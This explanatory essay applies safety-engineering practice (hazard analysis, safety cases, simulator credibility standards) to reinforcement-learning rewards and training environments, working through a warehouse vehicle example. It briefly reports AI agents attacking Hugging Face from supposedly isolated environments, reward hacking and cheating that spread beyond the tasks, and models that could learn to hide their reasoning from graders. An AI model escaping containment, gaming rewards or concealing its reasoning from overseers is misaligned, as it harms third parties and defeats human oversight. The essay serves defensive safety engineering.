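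Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a goal stated in logic cannot always be translated into a discounted reward. For some sets of states and actions, no such reward, even one that depends on the whole history, yields the right policy for every possible transition rule. Rewards averaged over an unlimited future work for "eventually" and "always" goals, but they lack the protection against small modelling errors that discounting gives.

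A robot whose goal is never to fall can either stay on a ledge or jump across a gap to solid ground. In reality, the ledge is perfectly safe and every jump fails. In a simulator with tiny errors, the robot has a one-in-a-million chance of slipping off the ledge at each step, and a jump has a one-in-a-million chance of success. Over an unlimited future, the simulated robot is certain to slip if it stays on the ledge, so the best policy in the simulator is to jump, which always fails in reality. Alur and colleagues prove that such reversals can happen however small the errors are. If the goal covers only the next 1,000 steps, staying on the ledge succeeds in 99.9 per cent of simulated runs and is clearly better.

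Learning directly in the real environment does not avoid the difficulty. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, consider an agent with two actions. One reaches the goal with probability p, and the other reaches a dead end with the same probability. Otherwise nothing happens. If p is one in a million, an agent that tries 10,000 actions has a 1 per cent chance of seeing anything change. In the other 99 per cent of cases it has to guess which action to repeat. For any fixed number of trials, some value of p is so small that the agent will probably have to guess.

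Yang and colleagues prove that an algorithm can guarantee near-optimal behaviour in every environment after a limited number of trials only if the goal is a formula whose truth can be decided within a fixed number of steps. This includes "stay 2 m away for the next 600 steps" but excludes "always stay 2 m away". *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) presents an algorithm that also covers formulas without such a limit, so its guarantee must depend on an additional condition.

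These results concern worst-case guarantees, and training may still work well in ordinary environments. For example, if the designer knows that p is at least 0.001, 3,000 trials are enough to find the right action with 95 per cent probability. Real robots also have a limited working life, so replacing "always" with a long but finite period usually makes little practical difference.

### Writing the right formula

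A proof shows that a system satisfies a formula, but not that the formula captures what the designer wanted. Safety engineers call checking the first verification and checking the second validation.

A misplaced bracket can change what a rule requires. "Always (busy implies outside)" keeps the office robot out of the conference room during every meeting. "(Always busy) implies outside" only requires the robot to be outside at the first step, and only if the room stays busy forever. A robot could walk in on every meeting and still satisfy it. A formula can also be true just because its condition is never met. "Whenever the sensor detects a person, slow down" holds in every run if the sensor is broken and never detects anyone.

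Most requirements begin as plain sentences that a person or a language model has to translate into logic, and everyday words don't always match the logical operators. An engineer who writes "keep the gate closed until the train has passed" probably wants the gate to stay closed if the train never comes. But the LTL operator *until* requires the train to pass at some point, so a run in which it never comes violates the rule.

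One check is to have two people or models translate the sentence independently. Software can then search for a run that satisfies one formula but not the other. For the gate, it would return the run in which the train never comes, and the engineer could decide whether that run is acceptable without reading either formula. If both translators leave out the same condition, this check won't reveal the omission, so designers still need another way to find missing conditions, such as hazard analysis.

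## Applying safety-engineering requirements to rewards and simulators

In hazard analysis, engineers start by listing the ways a machine could injure someone or destroy something. They then work out what would have to happen first, and write requirements to prevent it. Designers of training environments usually start with the task instead, and add a penalty when a trained policy does something alarming.

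### What makes a requirement rigorous

A sentence such as "the robot should be safe around people" gives a tester nothing to measure. A rigorous safety requirement meets six conditions:

- It comes from a named hazard, so a reader can see which harm it prevents.
- It has a measurable criterion that a test can pass or fail.
- It states the assumptions under which it holds.
- It is traceable, which means that each requirement has a link to its tests and each test to a requirement.
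- Somebody who did not write it has reviewed it.
- The team examines it again when anything it depends on changes.

Ordinary reward code and simulator settings tend to fall short on all six.

| Condition | What research code often contains |
|---|---|
| Named hazard | A penalty term, with no record of the harm behind it |
| Measurable criterion | A weight per newton of force, but no force that counts as too much |
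| Stated assumptions | Default values for friction, delay and contact |
| Traceability | One success rate for the whole task |
| Independent review | The author watches some episodes and adjusts the weights |
| Re-examination | A new engine version or discount factor, with no new tests |

The table is a generalisation, and the best evidence for it is the survey of driving rewards by Knox and colleagues, who found mostly trial-and-error design and incomplete documentation. Some industrial teams do better. Tedrake describes companies that write their requirements as objectives and constraints on a list of scenarios, each with its own starting conditions and noise. When engineers ran random tests of this kind on a robot that loads dishes into racks, they first found bugs in the simulator. Later tests exposed subtler problems, so the engineers added realistic noise to the robot's view of the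 rack.

Independent review is a limited safeguard. Experts reviewed the tasks in SWE-bench Verified before its release, but OpenAI's later audit still found serious faults in many of them. Reviewers do better when they have a list of hazards and assumptions to check the code against.

A safety requirement also differs from a reward in its purpose, which is to check the system rather than train it. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) distinguishes the *ideal specification* (what the designer wants), the *design specification* (the proxy the designer builds in) and the *revealed specification* (what the system does). In its example, the designer wants a robot to move a mug within a certain time without breaking anything, and the proxy might encourage distance from other objects and penalise slowness. A safety requirement states part of the ideal specification separately from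 the proxy, in a form that testers can compare with the robot's behaviour. It remains a useful check only if the designer doesn't also tune the policy to meet it.

### A vehicle that must not strike people

A driverless vehicle carries pallets through a warehouse where people also walk. Its designers plan to train the driving policy in a simulator, with a reward for each delivery and a small penalty for each second. All figures in this example are invented.

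The hazard is that the vehicle hits a person while it is moving. This could happen because it brakes too late or too weakly, its sensors miss the person, or someone steps out from behind a rack. Each cause needs a requirement. For late braking, the designers require the vehicle to stop before it touches anyone who was visible from at least 4 metres away. A test fails if the vehicle touches a person while moving, so a person walking into a parked vehicle doesn't count as a failure.

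The requirement applies under stated operating conditions: a dry concrete floor, a top speed of 2 metres per second, a load of up to one tonne, and people who walk at up to 1.6 metres per second. The gap the vehicle needs when a person walks straight towards it is

D = vτ + v²/2b + u(τ + v/b),

where v is the vehicle's speed, τ the delay before the brakes act, b the deceleration and u the walking speed. The first two terms are the distance the vehicle covers, and the last is the distance the person covers in the same time. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 2 m/s², the gap is 0.6 + 1.0 + 2.08 = 3.68 metres, which is within the 4 metres.

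The same formula applies to the person behind the rack. If people at a certain corner become visible only when the vehicle is 1.5 metres away, it has to pass the corner at no more than about 0.78 metres per second.

Next, the designers list what the simulator assumes and compare each item with the warehouse.

| Assumption | Simulator | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Braking | 2 m/s² | At least 2 m/s² in 60 loaded stops |
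| Delay from sensor to brakes | None | Up to 0.3 s |
| Pedestrians | Walk at up to 1.6 m/s and step aside when the vehicle is 5 m away | Nobody has measured this |

The second row reveals a hole. Without a delay, the simulated vehicle needs a gap of only 2.6 metres. The reward favours speed, so training will favour a policy that brakes at 2.6 metres over one that brakes earlier, and in simulation that policy never hits anyone. A real vehicle that braked at 2.6 metres would still be travelling at about 1 metre per second when it reached the person. The designers find this before training, without having to imagine the exploit, because completing the table requires measuring the delay. They then set the simulated delay to 0.3 seconds.

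The designers also have to decide where to enforce the requirement. A large enough bonus for fast deliveries could outweigh a penalty for contact, so they put the rule in a separate controller that the policy can't override. The controller starts an emergency stop as soon as the gap to a person falls to D, so the reward only has to make the vehicle useful. The designers could also write the rule as a temporal-logic formula so that software can check it in every run.

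### How much the tests prove

Suppose the vehicle meets people 200 times a day, and the designers want fewer than one strike in ten years, or one in 730,000 encounters. By the rule of three, they need about 2.2 million independent encounters without a failure to show this with 95 per cent confidence. A simulator can supply these encounters, but the 60 braking tests provide much weaker evidence. Even if all 60 stops reached 2 m/s², up to 4.9 per cent of stops could still fall short. The designers can run more physical tests or leave a margin. For example, if they assume a deceleration of 1.5 m/s² and cut the top speed to 1.75 m/s, the vehicle needs a gap of 3.89 metres and the requirement still holds.

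Aircraft engineers faced the same problem with ACAS II, a system that warns pilots of an impending mid-air collision and tells them how to avoid it. Tedrake's slides quote the safety study for Europe, which modeled encounters between aircraft from radar data recorded in 1998 and 2000 and used the model to calculate how much the system's logic reduced the risk. The calculation assumed that surveillance of the other aircraft was perfect and that pilots followed every instruction ideally. The study states both assumptions. It then combines the result with estimated probabilities for the other events in an *event tree*, a diagram of how events can lead to a collision.

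The warehouse simulator also reports every person's position perfectly, so its results cover only the branch of the tree in which the sensors detect the person. If the real sensors miss a person in one encounter out of 10,000, they will miss someone once every 50 days, however many simulated encounters end well. Many of those people would get out of the way, so the strike rate would be lower, but the designers need to estimate how many would.

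### Changes that reopen the case

Several ordinary changes would invalidate the argument, and the formula shows which ones.

| Change | Gap needed (m) | Within 4 m? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.68 | Yes |
| New sensor software adds 0.2 s of delay | 4.40 | No |
| Top speed rises to 2.5 m/s | 4.79 | No |
| Wet floor halves the braking | 6.28 | No |

The person who approves a software update may not know that 0.2 seconds matter, but they can learn this by following the link from the requirement to the assumption and its test. Further training doesn't change the gap, but it does change the policy, so the team has to repeat the tests that involve the policy.

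### A hole the process misses

Simulated pedestrians step aside when the vehicle is 5 metres away, so a policy can learn to clear an aisle by driving towards a group of people, which is quicker than waiting for them to finish talking. The vehicle never touches anyone, its emergency stop works as intended if someone does not move, and it passes all 2.2 million tests.

In the real warehouse, people who jump out of the way may step in front of a forklift. The designers' list of hazards includes contact with their own vehicle but not driving people into other dangers, so there is no requirement against it and no test for it. Measuring how real pedestrians behave would not help either, because the hole remains even if they step aside at 5 metres, as the simulator assumes.

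A reviewer who has worked in a warehouse might well think of this hazard. Otherwise, the designers have to discover it by observing the vehicle in use, for example by recording how often people hurry out of its way, and then add it to the list. Rudner and Toner consider subtle misspecifications like this more worrying than simulated robots that break the laws of physics. Physics violations usually get noticed long before deployment, whereas the subtle mistakes may appear only after a long time or at large scale.

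### What existing standards ask of simulators and tools

Engineers in other fields have relied on simulation for safety decisions for a long time, and their standards cover much of the ground above.

NASA wrote its standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. The original 2008 version required people who presented simulation results for an important decision to report how credible the results were by rating eight factors from 0 to 4. These included validation against the real system, the quality of the input data, the uncertainty of the results and how sensitive the results were to changes in the model. A simulation with a low rating could still be used, but the person making the decision would see the rating.

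European Union Regulation 2022/1426 sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles. Manufacturers may submit virtual tests as evidence if they show that the simulation tools are credible. The credibility assessment covers five properties: what the tools can do, how accurately they reproduce reality, whether their data and algorithms are sound, what skill and management their use requires, and whether they suit the purpose. Guidance from UNECE, the United Nations body that develops international vehicle regulations, lists the same five properties.

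ISO 26262 is the main standard for faults in the electronics of road vehicles. Under the 2018 edition's rules on confidence in software tools, manufacturers consider whether a fault in a tool could introduce an error into the vehicle or hide one, and how likely somebody is to notice. If a harmful fault could easily go unnoticed, they have to qualify the tool, for instance by testing it or by evaluating how its developers built it. The standard doesn't cover RoboTwin, which is a research benchmark, but the false contacts in PhysX would have been a clear case for qualification because they changed verdicts and even a video did not reveal the cause.

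The late-braking vehicle has no fault in that sense, because its brakes, sensors and software all work as built. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards in road vehicles that arise without a fault, when the intended function is inadequate for some situation or a person misuses it in a foreseeable way. It classifies scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. Manufacturers have to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones, such as the vehicle that herds people into the path of a forklift.

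These documents mainly concern simulators that people use to check a design. The errors in such a simulator don't depend on whether anyone benefits from them, so it makes sense to compare simulation with reality in a representative set of scenarios. A representative set is less suitable when a policy is trained in the simulator, because training moves the policy towards scenarios where an error increases its reward. ISO 26262's first consideration, whether a tool can introduce an error into the product, fits a training simulator well. But qualifying a tool for its expected uses offers little protection if the policy finds another way to use it.

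Developers can narrow the gap without a new standard. Dann and colleagues weight simulator errors by how often the trained policy encounters them, and a credibility assessment could do the same. Suppose the warehouse team validates its braking model on straight stops, but the trained policy is turning during 30 per cent of its stops. The validation then covers only 70 per cent of the policy's stops, and the team should test turning stops on the real vehicle. It would have to check the validation against the policy's stops again after each round of training.

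### Safety cases and learned components

A *safety case* connects requirements, assumptions and test results that are otherwise scattered across many documents. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Typically, the developer prepares one before a major decision, such as whether to deploy, and an independent party reviews it (*Safety cases for frontier AI*, 2024).

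For the vehicle, the main claim might be that it strikes a person less than once in ten years in this warehouse. The supporting claims would be that the sensors detect people, that the vehicle brakes in time, and that the designers have considered the hazards that matter. Evidence supports the first two directly. The third is the hardest to support, and the example failed on it.

A safety case is an argument rather than a proof. In a set of sketches for AI safety cases, Anthropic says a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible. It aims instead for a clear argument that others can check, ideally with a bound on the probability of catastrophe. A full case could run to hundreds of pages.

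AMLAS, a method from the University of York, guides engineers in building a safety case for a machine-learning component. Its six stages cover the component's role in the whole system, its safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. The method was designed for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. In that setting, engineers can write requirements for the data, such as how many pictures must show people crouching or carrying boxes.

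Reinforcement learning has no fixed dataset to examine, so the requirements have to apply to the simulator and reward, which determine the experience the policy generates for itself. AMLAS-RL, published in 2025, adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning and illustrates it with a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a goal without a collision. An example this small can show how to organise the argument, but not that the method would find the holes in a larger environment.

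### OpenAI's proposal for frontier training

Safety cases usually support a decision to put something into use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It was published on 28 September 2026, about two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI models as for aviation or nuclear power.

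OpenAI's training safety guidelines apply quite directly to environment definitions. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing) for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, lists using agents to find and repair faulty training environments, so that models can't score well by reward hacking. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that people should also review the datasets, and that developers should tune graders to penalise models that exploit their environments. Automatic graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model that earns reward for how its reasoning looks could learn to hide what it is doing.

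Several parts of the process Bu describes correspond to the conditions for a rigorous requirement. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses in the safety case, and the training team must answer it. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then each have a veto. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case, a plan to pause all affected training takes effect. Developers also keep an unalterable record of each agent's actions so that investigators can trace an incident to its causes.

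The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the list but doubted that doing everything on it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. The worry is that a team can carry out every listed measure and still lack an argument that the remaining risk is small. The warehouse vehicle had the same weakness, since it satisfied everything on a list that was missing an entry.

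In *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 post, OpenAI reports that it has since gone beyond a proposal and introduced safety cases. It says a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. It also says it trains its frontier models without live internet access. This is the company's own account, and the post is not itself a safety case that outsiders could check.

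Some outside checking has begun. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November, names four organisations that will assess its models and safeguards: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. One claim Apollo will examine concerns rewards and environments, namely that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, with access to training data, checkpoints and monitoring systems.

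The terms limit what the public will learn. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The same blogger argues that this falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Even so, most training environments have never received this much independent review.

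### What is binding

Only a few of these documents have legal force, and their scope is narrow.

| Document | Applies to | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Approval of fully automated vehicles | Binding |
| UNECE guidance on virtual testing | Assessment of automated vehicles | Guidance |
| NASA-STD-7009 | Simulations that support important NASA decisions | Binding where a NASA programme or contract adopts it |
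| ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 | Road vehicles | Voluntary, unless a law or contract requires them |
| AMLAS and AMLAS-RL | Machine-learning components | Published methods, voluntary |
| OpenAI's September guidelines | Frontier reinforcement learning runs | Company proposal, partly in use |

A warehouse vehicle falls under other rules, including ISO 3691-4, a standard for driverless industrial trucks. Frontier language models also have binding rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes how the company intends to comply with California's frontier AI law and the EU AI Act. But the framework's risk process covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally. The September guidelines concern an earlier stage, when a reward can still shape the model. A company that falls short at that stage is accountable mostly to itself.

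### Cost, numbers and goals that resist measurement

The most obvious objection is the cost. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI tightened the security of its training environments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports substantial engineering work, significant costs and delays to research, and monitoring that adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covers. Hazard analysis and documentation add to these costs of containment and monitoring.

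In 2021, Rudner and Toner judged existing methods against misspecification too hard to apply or too expensive for many systems, and none came with a guarantee. Some checks have become much cheaper since. At SimAudit's rate of $0.78 and 18 minutes per task, auditing 10,000 environments would cost $7,800 and take 3,000 hours of running time, which a team could spread over many machines. A person spending two hours on each environment would need more than ten years of full-time work.

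Developers now generate environments by the thousand, so nobody can write a separate safety case for each. They could review a random sample instead. If a sample of 300 has no serious faults, at most about 1 per cent of the whole set is likely to be faulty, but that could still be 100 environments out of 10,000. Training would then reinforce behaviour that exploits those faults, as it did with the leaked solutions in CodeWorld.

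Strict requirements are more efficient when applied to the parts that environments share. For example, ten thousand coding tasks may run in the same kind of sandbox and use the same program to collect test results. Requiring that no task's files contain the finished solution, and testing for this automatically, protects all of them. Faults in an individual task's instructions or tests would still get through, but each would affect only that task.

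Nobody has a good test for some other goals, such as giving wise advice or driving considerately in a warehouse. But a safety requirement only has to exclude a particular harm, not capture the whole goal. For example, a team can measure whether a warehouse vehicle stops before it touches a person. This works less well for harms that are vague or slow, such as people gradually giving up part of the warehouse to the machines. For those, a team can rely on little more than observation and complaints.

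Formal requirements can also turn into paperwork. Rudner and Toner describe organisations that want staff to understand a topic and so require a yearly training session, which people sit through and ignore. A required safety case can fail the same way. If a training run can't start without one, the people writing it have a reason to write whatever the reviewers will accept. Dissenting reports and vetoes help only if people can use them without serious consequences for themselves.

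The usual answer to all these objections is to match the effort to the possible harm.

| Worst plausible outcome | Example | Reasonable minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Wasted computing time | An agent in a toy game | Scripted policies and a look at some episodes |
| Misleading scores or bad habits | Coding tasks in a closed sandbox | Automatic audits, strict requirements for shared parts, human review of a sample |
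| Injury or damage outside the laboratory | A vehicle near people, or an agent that could reach real networks | Hazard analysis, measured assumptions, independent review and a safety case |

Matching requirements to the severity of possible harm is a sound principle that other industries use. ISO 26262, for example, demands more for faults that could kill people than for faults that could cause minor injuries. For training environments, the difficulty is choosing the row. The Hugging Face attack began as an evaluation in supposedly isolated environments, which anyone who trusted the isolation would have placed in the middle row. In Anthropic's 2025 experiment, the effects of learning to cheat spread well beyond the coding tasks. A developer therefore has to judge an environment by what the policy could do if it escaped or carried learned behavior into other settings, which depends on how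 capable the policy is. An environment that belonged in the middle row for one model may need a safety case when it is used to train a more capable one.
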